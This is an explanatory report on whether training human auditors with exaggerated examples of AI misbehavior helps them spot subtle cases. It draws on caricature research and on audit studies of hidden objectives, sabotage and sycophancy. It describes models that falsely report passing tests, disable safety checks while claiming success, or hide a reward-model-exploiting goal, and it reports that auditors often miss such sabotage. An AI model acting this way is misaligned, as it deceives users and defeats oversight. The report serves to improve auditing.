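# Training human auditors with exaggerated examples of AI misbehavior

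## What auditors try to notice, and how well they do it

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, want to know how those models behave before many people rely on them. Much of the checking is automated, but people also read what a model wrote, or a log of what it did on a computer, and decide whether it misbehaved. In this report, an auditor is anyone who does this. The work is hard because the signs of misbehavior are often faint and honest models make mistakes that look much the same.

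One idea for making auditors better at noticing misbehavior comes from research on faces. People who study a caricature, a drawing that exaggerates a face's distinctive features, sometimes recognize the real face better afterwards. Auditors might likewise start with exaggerated examples, which are training cases in which someone has made the signs of misbehavior stronger than usual. The hope is that this training would transfer, meaning that auditors would also improve on cases unlike the training cases, especially subtle ones with signs as faint as those in real work. No published study seems to have trained auditors this way and then tested them on subtle cases. The reasons to try it come from related research on how people learn to tell similar things apart, and from what auditors get wrong now.

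### Deception, sycophancy and sabotage

A model deceives when it leads someone to believe something that the model's own information indicates is false. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant whether the tests pass. The assistant has just run them, two failed, and it replies that everything works. It could also deceive the user with a true statement, by reporting that forty-eight tests passed and leaving the user to assume there were only forty-eight. A model that misremembers a date, however, has only made a mistake. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes factual falsity from a deliberate attempt to create a false belief. It also cites the finding that people detect deception barely above chance. That finding concerns people judging other people's statements, and an auditor with a log of the failed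 tests has more evidence.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts support. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that consistently calls cleaning up after pets good, but calls it bad when told only that the user doesn't prefer it. Across 17 models, they found reversals of this kind in 5% to 56% of responses.

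Sabotage is when a model deliberately spoils work that it appears to be doing properly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an engineer asks a model to repair a safety-monitoring service that keeps crashing. The model stops the crashes by switching off the checks that the service exists to perform, then announces that the service now works. A careless programmer might have done something similar, so auditors have trouble telling whether the damage was deliberate.

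An audit combines such judgments into an investigation. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues compare the target to a corporate spy who does a good job while pursuing a private agenda, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The auditor has to find out whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing a goal its makers never intended. The auditor talks to the model, or has another AI system do so in many staged situations, then reads the records, forms a suspicion, tries to provoke the behavior again and writes up a verdict with some degree of confidence. Some auditors can also search the model's training text, or look inside the network for patterns of activity associated with particular ideas. Others can only send messages and read replies.

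### Exaggeration in training, exaggeration as an aid, and plain practice

The proposal uses exaggerated examples only in training. Auditors then work with ordinary transcripts and ordinary tools, so any benefit depends on what they retain from the training.

Exaggerating training examples differs from exaggerating the case under review. Software can, for instance, amplify the flaws in a deepfake video while a viewer decides whether it is real. This may be useful, but good results with the amplifier on don't show that the viewer has learned anything. The software must also enlarge real flaws without inventing any, in a case where nobody yet knows the answer. Exaggerating a training example is easier because the trainer chose it and knows what is wrong with it.

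Auditors can also practise on real cases, judging ordinary transcripts and learning the right answers as they go. This is the natural alternative to training on exaggerated examples, since the two compete for the same training time. If auditors trained on exaggerated examples did better than auditors with no training, the exaggeration might have contributed nothing, because any practice with feedback could have produced the same improvement.

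### How to measure detection

Suppose an auditor reviews 100 bad transcripts and 100 good ones, and flags 70 of the bad ones and 20 of the good ones. The hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Neither number means much without the other, because an auditor who flagged everything would have a hit rate of 100%.

Psychologists combine the two rates with a simple model. Every case arouses some amount of suspicion in the auditor. For good cases the amounts form a bell curve, and for bad cases they form a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The auditor flags a case when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. To find it, convert each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. For 70% the z-score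 is 0.524, and for 20% it is −0.842. Then:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.524 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.37

A d' of zero would mean that the curves lie on top of each other and the auditor is guessing. The same two z-scores locate the threshold:

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.524 − 0.842) ≈ 0.16

Zero is the midpoint between the curves. A positive value means the auditor requires somewhat more evidence than at the midpoint before flagging, so this auditor is slightly cautious.

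Suppose a colleague flags 80 of the bad transcripts and 30 of the good ones. A manager who counted only catches would prefer the colleague, but both auditors have a d' of 1.37. They differ only in their threshold, which is 0.16 for the first auditor and −0.16 for the colleague. A training course that turned the first auditor into the second would raise the hit rate without improving the ability to tell bad transcripts from good ones. This is a serious possibility for a method that begins by showing people flagrant misbehavior.

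Auditors often give a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no. These scores can be evaluated with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Under the bell-curve model, a d' of 1.37 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83. Both auditors above would have that AUROC, because it does not depend on where they set their thresholds.

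None of these measures depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, but the usefulness of a flag does. Give the 70-and-20 auditor 1,000 transcripts of which half are bad. The result is 350 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so about 78% of the flags are right. If only ten of the 1,000 are bad, the same auditor produces seven correct flags and 198 wrong ones, and about 3% are right. The auditor's skill is the same in both piles. (Rarity may also change how auditors themselves behave, which is a separate problem.)

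### How auditors do against planted faults

To score an auditor, researchers need to know what is wrong with the model, so they give it a fault on purpose. Such a model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In 2025 Marks and colleagues built one at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and had four teams investigate it without telling them what was wrong.

The fault was an odd kind of sycophancy toward reward models, the programs that companies commonly use during training to score a chatbot's answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks, and it also exploited the other five without being trained to. It had learned the general aim of getting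 high scores from reward models, even when it had information that users would not want the result. Further training taught it not to disclose this aim.

Three teams had access to the model's internal numbers and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. One researcher, working alone, found it in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into recognizable concepts. A larger group with the same access spent 31 researcher-hours, and the team that agreed not to use the tool took ten researcher-hours. The fourth team, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages and read its replies. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours without finding the objective and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors the objective caused.

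The results depended heavily on access to the training data, so they are not a fair comparison of the teams' skill. The successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 items in the data they could search. The team without the data did notice strange behavior. For example, the model gave itself an average of 8.5 when asked to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10. But the team could not rule out more ordinary explanations, such as that someone had trained the model to do each strange thing separately. With the training data, it could have ruled out many of these. The comparison is also limited because there were only four teams, of unequal size and background, and because the training data may not contain a written explanation of real misbehavior.

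Treutlein and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave a human auditor an easier test. They prepared five versions of one Claude model. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it, and two were benign. An automated agent tried about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. The auditor, a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to tell the saboteurs from the benign models, and classified all five correctly. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

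Five correct answers out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because coin flips would produce that result once in 32 attempts. A hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero also don't give a finite d'. On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage correctly, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of notes into one report, partly because even the benign models behaved erratically. The human succeeded by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores. Scores for merely bizarre behavior were a good guide to which transcripts to read.

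So the human contributed by looking in the right place, where the signs were strong. Treutlein and colleagues expect auditing to be much harder when a model's unhelpful actions look like honest mistakes.

Auditors did worse against a more careful opponent. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.59 for human auditors, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Auditors who learned the truth after each case did not clearly improve, though many completed only a few cases. Larger distortions of the results were not consistently easier to catch.

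An exaggerated example has to make the signs of misbehavior easier for auditors to notice, and increasing the damage may not do that.

### How users do with sycophantic chatbots

Most of the evidence on noticing sycophancy comes from users. They are not auditors, and they usually have something else on their minds.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 students with a basic grasp of machine learning two faulty programs each to fix with the help of two chatbots. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other tended to correct them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and about 5% with the sycophantic one, yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. In interviews afterwards, seven students described a difference related to sycophancy. The other 17 (71%)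 missed it. Five of them mentioned something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve had noticed no difference.

People who miss something while busy may still be able to see it. Nobody had told the students that the chatbots differed, and some sensed a difference but blamed themselves for asking worse questions. One said that a person stuck in their own head follows the same path and doesn't notice. In the interviews, twelve students described everyday chatbots that went to great lengths to agree with them, so these students knew what sycophancy was. By the participant numbers that Bo and colleagues give, only four of those twelve were among the seven who had spotted it in the experiment.

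Larger studies suggest the same, though their measures are less direct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants wrote freely about their conversations with a chatbot. Of those who had a sycophantic chatbot, 7% mentioned that it was objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had a non-sycophantic one. These figures count only people who raised the point themselves. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model: ordinary, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, or instructed to put accuracy first. Ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones. The accuracy-first version scored lower, averaging 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for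 the strongly sycophantic version.

On a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the ordinary version ended up correct 59.6% of the time and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Despite this gap, approval of the two versions did not visibly differ. Approval doesn't show whether people detected the sycophancy, however, because someone may notice flattery and like it. The ordinary model was also not a neutral baseline, since it already agreed with the user's stated view on 71.7% of the questions in one benchmark.

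Warning people about a sycophantic chatbot may not reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,800 recruits, of whom 2,610 remained for the analysis. Each discussed a real quarrel from their own life with a chatbot that had been instructed to treat their conduct as justified. Some saw no banner above the chat, and some saw one saying only that the chatbot was AI. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, with or without a further sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on how far people thought themselves in the right or on their willingness to make amends.

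The contrast in that title is a little sharper than the results support. The warnings lowered people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but both are close to the statistically significant 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. The safer reading is that a general warning has very little effect. It also applies to the chatbot as a whole, so people still have to work out which replies to doubt.

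One finding from economics is less gloomy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a range of decisions, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger, and recorded which way each person was leaning before an AI system advised them. The system offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without advice. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and discount it. When they made the system even more sycophantic, the effect shrank and participants found the system less useful and less enjoyable, so they must have noticed some of the excess. These results are more reassuring about users than about auditors, who have to identify which particular reply went wrong and can't do that by applying a sensible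 average discount.

### What the auditors might be short of

An auditor may miss misbehavior because they don't know which cues matter. A cue is any feature of a case that helps distinguish misbehavior from acceptable behavior. The auditor may also know the cues but be paying attention to something else, or run out of time. Or the material they are given may not show whether misbehavior occurred.

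People can recognize strong sycophancy when they are looking for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rate the chatbot on specific points, such as whether it questioned the user's assumptions and whether it flattered excessively. Chatbots instructed to agree and flatter scored higher than chatbots instructed to challenge the user, both overall and on each of the scale's three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People in an earlier study also saw large differences in how much the two kinds of chatbot agreed, challenged and flattered. The raters who used the scale had good questions, no stake in the conversation and examples from the two extremes, and the study cannot show how much each of these helped. The results do suggest that exaggerated examples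 of sycophancy contain cues that untrained people can see, but nobody has tested whether seeing those cues helps people recognize faint cases.

Some cues are also better than others. Naveed and Fain used another AI model to score their chatbots on published tests, and the mildly and strongly sycophantic versions validated users equally often, in 94.3% of replies. But the strong version accepted the user's framing of a situation in 71.6% of replies, compared with 58.8% for the mild one, and sided with both parties to the same quarrel in 62.7% of cases, compared with 40.7%. An auditor who goes by warmth could not tell which version was more sycophantic. Training could plausibly supply the missing knowledge of which cues to use.

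Attention is harder to judge. The students who could describe sycophancy but still missed it needed something other than a definition. Practice might help auditors notice a cue even when they are thinking about other things, and exaggerated examples might speed that up, but this is a guess. When an auditor has two hours for 2,100 transcripts, better sorting software may help more than being better at noticing cues. The team that spent more than 70 hours on the hidden objective had plenty of time compared with the researcher who needed 90 minutes.

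Training helps auditors least when they lack the information they need. Jiang and colleagues built automatic detectors for the reversals described earlier and gave them only the model's reply, without the question or the answer that the model gives when nobody states a preference. They also told the models not to open their replies with remarks that would give away the user's preference. The best detector, trained on thousands of labeled replies, reached an average AUROC of 0.70. Two general-purpose language models without this training scored 0.59 and 0.54. A human reading the same replies would have the same difficulty, because a reply is a reversal only if it departs from an earlier answer, which the human wouldn't see.

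Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user reasons flawlessly and talks for 100 rounds with a chatbot that may choose what to mention based on what the user wants to hear. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic became certain of something false less often than users who trusted it. They remained vulnerable even when the chatbot could state only true facts, because knowing that it was selecting facts did not tell them which ones it had left out.

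An auditor in that position has to get the missing information by asking the model the neutral question, requesting the log or obtaining the training data. Exaggerated examples might teach an auditor to suspect that something is missing, but they cannot supply it.

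## What caricature studies say about what to exaggerate

An artist needs some idea of what faces usually look like to draw a caricature. A computer must be given that information as numbers, and the calculation shows what a trainer would have to decide before exaggerating misbehavior.

### How to compute a caricature

Start with an average face, measured feature by feature. Find how the face in question differs from it, multiply the difference, and add the result back to the average:

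caricature = average + (1 + a) × (face − average)

The number a sets the strength. At zero the formula returns the original face, and at 0.5 every difference from the average grows by 50%. Negative values produce an anticaricature, which is closer to the average than the original face is, and at −1 the result is the average face.

Suppose the average face has eyes 62 mm apart and a nose 50 mm long, and one person has eyes 66 mm apart and a nose 49 mm long.

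| Version | Distance between eyes | Length of nose |
|---|---|---|
| Average face (a = −1) | 62 mm | 50 mm |
| Anticaricature (a = −0.5) | 64 mm | 49.5 mm |
| The person's own face (a = 0) | 66 mm | 49 mm |
| Caricature (a = 0.5) | 68 mm | 48.5 mm |

The caricature moves the eyes by 2 mm and changes the nose by only half a millimeter. The eyes change more because they were further from the average. The formula treats all features alike, so nobody had to specify that the eyes matter more.

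Using the wrong average can reverse the direction of the exaggeration. If the average came from a population whose eyes are typically 68 mm apart, this person's eyes would count as close-set, and the same formula would move them inward to 65 mm.

### Why exaggeration might help

Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, proposed that people remember a face largely by how it differs from a typical one. On this distinctiveness account, a caricature exaggerates the information that viewers use to recognize the face. To test this, they used Brennan's program, which represented each face as 169 points joined by 37 lines and increased each point's difference from a typical face to make a caricature, or reduced it to make an anticaricature. Twenty Stanford graduate students then tried to name drawings of people from their own department. They took an average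 of 3.2 seconds to name caricatures, 6.4 seconds for accurate drawings and 12.3 seconds for anticaricatures.

This is the direct caricature effect, in which an exaggerated picture is easier to recognize than an accurate one. Here the students named caricatures faster, but not reliably more often. They named 33% of the caricatures, 38% of the accurate drawings and 27% of the anticaricatures, differences small enough to be due to chance.

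The effect also seemed to depend on knowing the person. When 20 undergraduates who had never met the people drawn compared the drawings with photographs, or with their memory of photographs they had just studied for a minute, they judged the accurate drawings the best likenesses. But *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions*, which describes a later experiment, reports no benefit for faces that participants already knew and some benefit from exaggerated shape for faces they didn't. Perhaps caricatures help whenever recognition is difficult. The Stanford drawings had no shading or hair color, and students who knew the people still failed to name about two-thirds of the drawings. Participants in the later experiment had a comparatively long look at each picture.

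Animals show something similar. *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) describes a classic experiment in which Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to light at 550 nanometers but not at 560. The birds then preferred 540 to 550, though their responses dropped sharply at 530. Psychologists call this peak shift because the strongest response has moved away from the unrewarded light.

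The psychologist Kenneth Spence had already suggested a mechanism. Reward creates a tendency to respond, strongest at 550 and weaker on either side. The lack of reward at 560 creates a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way, and the bird's behavior reflects the difference. To put invented numbers on it, let each tendency have a strength of 100 at its own wavelength, 80 at a distance of 10 nanometers, 41 at 20 and 14 at 30. Then:

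- at 550, the response is 100 − 80 = 20
- at 540, it is 80 − 41 = 39
- at 530, it is 41 − 14 = 27

The bird responds most strongly to a light it first saw in the test. This would explain why a caricature can be easier to recognize than the face itself. But a trainer wants to go in the opposite direction, from exaggerated cases to subtle ones, and in this model that transfer is poor. If the bird trains on the easier contrast, with 540 rewarded and 560 not, its response to 550 is 80 − 80 = 0, compared with 20 for the bird that trained on 550 itself. If auditors learned only in this way, it would be better to train them on subtle cases from the start.

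Livesey and McLaren asked 32 people to sort two nearly identical greens, one slightly yellower and one slightly bluer, by pressing a left or right key. After 48 practice trials with feedback, participants were still right only about two-thirds of the time. They then sorted 15 colors, ranging from greenish yellow to greenish blue, without feedback. At first they showed a peak shift, doing best with colors a little beyond the two they had practiced on and less well with the extremes. As the test went on, the decline at the extremes disappeared. A second experiment linked the early peak shift to being unable to describe how the two greens differed.

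Livesey and McLaren argue that the wider range of colors gave people the information they needed to find a rule. Someone who has noticed that bluer colors go on the right can apply that rule to any color in the range, however far it is from the practice colors.

This suggests that exaggerated examples would help auditors mainly by revealing a rule that also applies to subtle cases. An auditor who learned only what flagrant misbehavior looks like might get little help from comparing new cases with those examples when the signs were weak. This is an inference, since Livesey and McLaren did not test whether obvious cases improve judgment of difficult ones.

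### Studying a caricature, then recognizing the real face

The training proposal rests more directly on the reverse-caricature effect, which is better recognition of an unexaggerated item after studying an exaggerated version of it. In *The Reverse-Caricature Effect Revisited*, Rodríguez, Bortfeld and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect with three-dimensional models of 40 faces, shown from the front and without skin coloring. They first adjusted the faces to be equally far from the average face, measuring distance relative to how much faces normally vary. Without that step, the same value of *a* would have made some faces much more distinctive than others.

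Rodríguez and colleagues then ran a calibration study to find out how much exaggeration to use. Ninety-nine students in seven groups each studied ten faces, seeing every face twice for three seconds, and then tried to pick them out from among 30 new ones. Each group saw a single level of exaggeration throughout, from a = −0.64 to a = +0.64. Sensitivity was close to chance for the strongest anticaricatures and rose with the level of exaggeration. The researchers chose −0.21 and +0.21 for the main experiments because this was the smallest exaggeration that made a reliable difference. They called faces at −0.21 "veridical" (true to life) and faces at +0.21 caricatures.

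In each main experiment, three groups studied the same ten people. One group studied and was tested on plain faces, and another studied and was tested on caricatures. The third studied caricatures and then had to recognize the plain versions, as an auditor trained on exaggerated examples would have to recognize unexaggerated misbehavior.

| Experiment | Students | Study time for each face | Faces in the test | Advantage of studying caricatures, for plain test faces |
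|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 3 seconds, twice | From the front | 0.57 standard deviations |
| 2 | 102 | 3 seconds, once | From the front | 0.80 standard deviations |
| 3 | 102 | 6 seconds, once | Turned at random by up to 5 degrees | 0.68 standard deviations |

The last column shows the difference between the two groups tested on plain faces, calculated from the t statistics that Rodríguez and colleagues report and measured in units of the spread of students' d' scores. The students who had studied caricatures did better in all three experiments. This is surprising in the first two, because the other group had studied the same pictures used in the test. The third experiment used slightly turned test faces so that students couldn't rely on matching one picture with another.

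These are respectable effects from a few seconds of study, but the "plain" faces had been made less distinctive than the originals. At a = −0.21, their differences from the average face were about a fifth smaller. The caricatures' differences were about a fifth larger than the originals', which made them 53% larger than those of the plain faces. No group in the main experiments studied unaltered faces (a = 0). The results therefore show that studying a more distinctive version of a face helps people recognize a less distinctive one, but they leave open whether the more distinctive version has to be an exaggeration. A trainer might do just as well by choosing real cases in which the signs are clear.

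A more serious limit for auditors is that the students had to recognize ten people whose faces they had already studied. An auditor who has studied a hundred sabotaged transcripts will probably never see any of them again, and has to recognize sabotage in new transcripts. A comparable experiment would have students study caricatures of several members of one family and then pick out relatives they had never seen.

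Researchers also disagree somewhat about how long people must study a face for the effect to appear. In earlier experiments, students spent 60 seconds on each face, seen at an angle, and the researchers believed that less time would not be enough. In a follow-up, Rodríguez and colleagues found the effect after three seconds. The views, faces and tests all differed, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

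The earlier researchers also compared moderate and extreme caricatures, and their results suggest that more exaggeration is not always better. Students recognized 90% of plain faces they had studied as moderate caricatures and 83.5% of those they had studied plain. With extreme caricatures, the rates were 85.5% and 86%, so caricatures no longer helped students recognize the faces they had studied.

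Caricatures also help people learn to identify aircraft. In *Helping the cognitive system learn*, Dror, Stevenage and Ashworth (2008) trained 113 people to identify aircraft from any angle, and caricatures helped most when the aircraft were hard to tell apart. The benefit for later recognition was smaller among people who had practiced well beyond the point of mastery. These results suggest using exaggeration early in training and for difficult distinctions. As in the face studies, though, people were learning to identify particular things.

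### From familiar examples to new ones

Two small training studies come closer to what auditors need. *Neurocognitive effects of a training program for poor face recognizers* (2022) describes a pilot with 48 young adults who scored badly on face recognition tests. Sixteen trained on faces with exaggerated shapes, 16 trained on faces with exaggerated texture (the coloring and shading of the skin), and 16 were on a waiting list. Training took six sessions over three weeks, with ten unfamiliar faces in each session. The researchers then gave standard tests with different faces.

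The improvements were small and depended on what the researchers had exaggerated. Training on exaggerated shape made people better at judging whether two pictures showed the same person, while training on exaggerated texture made them better at learning new faces. The people who waited had no practice, so training on ordinary photographs might have produced the same gains. This is a weaker objection to the difference between the two trained groups, which practiced the same amount but improved at different things. With 16 people in each group the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the choice of feature matters as well as the amount of exaggeration.

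The other study is about recognizing emotions in voices. *Enhancing socio-emotional communication and quality of life in young cochlear implant recipients* (Schweinberger and von Eiff, 2022) reports early results from 15 adults who hear through cochlear implants. The participants did about 30 daily seven-minute sessions with voice recordings that exaggerated disgust, fear, happiness or sadness. Afterwards they recognized those four emotions better, and part of the gain remained about eight weeks later. They also seemed to improve with speakers they had not heard in training, though by less.

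Auditing is more like recognizing fear in a stranger's voice than recognizing a face seen a minute ago, because both auditor and listener have to find a known category in a new case. But the study had no control group, and Schweinberger and von Eiff call the findings preliminary. They also found no consistent benefit for emotions that were missing from the training. If training auditors works the same way, exaggerated examples of sycophancy would do little to help them notice sabotage, and a course would need examples of both.

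(Researchers have also used exaggerated speech sounds to teach people to hear difficult contrasts, but that work mostly concerns the order of the examples, which is a later topic.)

### Amplified deepfakes

Judging whether an unfamiliar video is fake is even more like auditing, and researchers have used exaggeration there with impressive results. In *Deepfake Caricatures*, Fosco, Josephs and colleagues (2022) showed volunteers fake videos of faces and had them paint over the parts that looked unnatural. The researchers used these markings to train software to predict where people would see flaws. The software multiplies the difference between each frame and the next, but only in the places it has marked as suspicious, which makes faces in fake videos ripple and warp.

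This is close to the formula for faces, but it uses the neighboring frame instead of the average. The software uses the volunteers' markings to select which differences to enlarge. Without them, it would exaggerate every blink and lip movement.

Fosco and colleagues tested amplification on 50 difficult fakes and 50 real videos, with 30 people in each condition. The hit rate was 53% for people working unaided, 78% with a text label on the fakes, and 94% with amplified flaws. In another experiment, amplification helped even when people saw a video for only 0.3 seconds.

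In all these comparisons, the amplified flaws were on screen while people made their judgments. Fosco and colleagues did not test the same people afterwards on videos without amplification.

The larger follow-up also didn't test whether practice on amplified fakes helps people judge plain ones. In *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (2023), Josephs, Fosco and Oliva found that people watching plain videos had a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. People watching amplified fakes had a hit rate of 95%, which stayed above 92% when the videos were brief or blurry, when fakes were rare and when viewers had a second task. In the published version, *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, they explain that each participant saw either plain fakes or amplified ones because they worried that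 mixing the two would shift people's thresholds. That was sensible for their purposes, but adding a set of plain videos at the end of the session would have been enough to test whether the practice carried over.

This material would also be flawed as training, because the researchers amplified only the fakes and, in the standard version of the task, told participants after every video whether they had been right. Participants could quickly learn that a rippling face means a fake, which wouldn't help them spot fakes that don't ripple. In the calibration study by Rodríguez and colleagues, the new faces were exaggerated as much as the studied ones, so participants couldn't use exaggeration to tell them apart.

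Auditor training could easily go wrong in the same way. If a designer rewrites the bad transcripts to make the misbehavior more obvious but leaves the good ones untouched, trainees may learn to spot the rewriting instead of the misbehavior. The designer should rewrite good transcripts too, for instance by making an honest mistake more glaring without making it dishonest.

The published article also describes a second study that resembles a training course. Each of 298 people watched plain videos and rated how likely each one was to be fake. After each rating, they saw either a written verdict or the amplified version, both always correct, and could then change their answer. Each person in the amplification group therefore judged dozens of plain videos and saw the flaws enlarged right after each judgment.

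If that group's first ratings improved more over the session than those of the group with written verdicts, that would be evidence that amplification teaches people something. Josephs and colleagues analyzed final accuracy, final confidence, and how often and how far people changed their answers, none of which shows whether people learned from amplification. The first ratings might, and analyzing them would take much less work than running a new experiment.

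### Deciding what to enlarge in a transcript

No one can average transcripts the way Brennan's program averaged faces. Rhodes and colleagues thought their account might extend to dogs, birds and other things that a fixed set of matching points can describe, but transcripts have no such points. The designer of an exaggerated example has to use judgment instead of the formula, starting by deciding what normal behavior looks like.

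The best baseline is probably the same kind of model doing the same task acceptably, with ordinary mistakes. In the sabotage test by Treutlein and colleagues, even the benign models behaved erratically. A designer who used flawless work as the baseline would mistake clumsiness for a sign of sabotage, and exaggerating that clumsiness would teach auditors to flag incompetence.

Trainees also need to see typical behavior, because an auditor who has read only exaggerated misbehavior has nothing to compare it with. Rodríguez and colleagues suspect that their students benefited from getting a sense of what was typical in the set of faces, and that the effect might shrink or vanish if people saw the faces in isolation.

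The next decision is which differences to enlarge. A caricature of a face enlarges whatever is unusual about that one person, but an auditor needs to learn what bad cases have in common. A formula for that purpose would be:

exaggerated case = case + b × (average bad case − average good case)

Suppose a coding assistant writes a dishonest 900-word report containing two statements that the log contradicts. Good and bad reports both average 300 words, but bad ones average two contradicted statements and good ones have none. With a = 1 and the good reports as the baseline, the formula for faces would produce a 1,500-word report with four contradicted statements, and a trainee might conclude that long reports are suspicious. With b = 1, the formula for categories would leave the length at 900 words and raise the number of contradicted statements to four. Few features of a real transcript are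 so easy to count, but a designer can ask whether bad cases in general differ from good ones in any given feature.

Naveed and Fain compared a mildly sycophantic chatbot with a strongly sycophantic one. The two validated users equally often, but the strong one accepted the user's framing more often. A caricature made by multiplying the differences between them would therefore exaggerate the acceptance of framing and leave the validation unchanged. A person writing an exaggerated example by hand would be tempted to add compliments instead.

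The designer must also distinguish the harm from the cue that reveals it. Suppose an assistant runs 50 tests, two fail, and its report says that the tests look good, although the log shows the failures several hundred lines earlier. The designer could increase the harm by making the tested program one that controls a hospital's infusion pumps. The lie would be far more dangerous but just as hard to notice, because an auditor would still have to find the two lines in the log and compare them with the report. The designer could instead enlarge the cue by moving the failures to just above the report and having the report say that all 50 tests passed. The harm would be no greater than in the original example, but most readers would notice the contradiction.

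More harm may sometimes bring more visible signs, but after the results of Shenoy and colleagues a designer can't count on it.

A designer could also give the assistant a sneering or sinister tone. Trainees would spot these examples immediately and score well, but they would have learned to look for a tone that is absent from most real cases, since an assistant that misreports its tests can be as polite as an honest one. Exaggerating an irrelevant feature may be worse than not exaggerating at all, because it lets trainees succeed in training without learning the relevant one.

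Even with the right cue, exaggeration can go too far. Rhodes and colleagues noticed that their program sometimes moved part of the lower lip above the upper lip, or an eye above its eyebrow. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* reports that very strong caricatures engage parts of the brain that respond to objects. The equivalent in a transcript might be a contradiction so crude that no current model would write it, which trainees would treat as a joke. The same article mentions earlier evidence that ordinary faces look more average after people look at caricatures. Similarly, faint misbehavior could seem normal to auditors after a morning of flagrant cases.

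To find cues worth exaggerating, a designer could follow Fosco and colleagues and ask experienced auditors to mark the passages that revealed each bad case. But the volunteers who painted over the deepfakes saw only fakes, so their markings show what looks wrong to people, which may not be what separates fakes from real videos. Auditors should therefore mark a mixture of good and bad transcripts without knowing which are which. If they mark a feature as often in the good transcripts as in the bad ones, the designer should not exaggerate it.

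## Making examples of misbehavior at several strengths

After choosing a cue, a designer needs several versions of the same case, with the cue ranging from faint to obvious. They can write the versions by hand, tell a model how badly to misbehave, use a model trained to misbehave, or alter a model's internal activity while it writes. These methods differ in how precisely they set the cue's strength and in what else they change by accident.

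### One flawed plan, five replies

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to quit a job and put $60,000 of savings into a lunch van. The user expects to sell 40 meals a day, 20 days a month, at $9 each. Ingredients and packaging cost $6 a meal, and the van's other costs are $6,000 a month. Selling 800 meals at a $3 margin would bring in $2,400 a month, so the van would lose $3,600 a month even if the forecast came true. The user hasn't noticed this and asks what the chatbot thinks.

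| Strength | Sycophantic reply | Honest partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives friendly advice on permits and menus and leaves out the loss | Gives the same advice, with one tip replaced by a sentence about the loss |
| 2 | Mentions that margins may be "a little tight at first" | Mentions, just as gently, that the van would lose $3,600 a month |
| 3 | Agrees that 40 meals a day is enough | Explains that the van needs to sell 100 meals a day to break even |
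| 4 | Calls the finances excellent and urges the user to quit now | Cheers the user on and urges them to keep the job until the prices change |
| 5 | Declares that the plan cannot fail and suggests borrowing for three more vans | Is just as excited for the user and begs them not to buy even one van at these prices |

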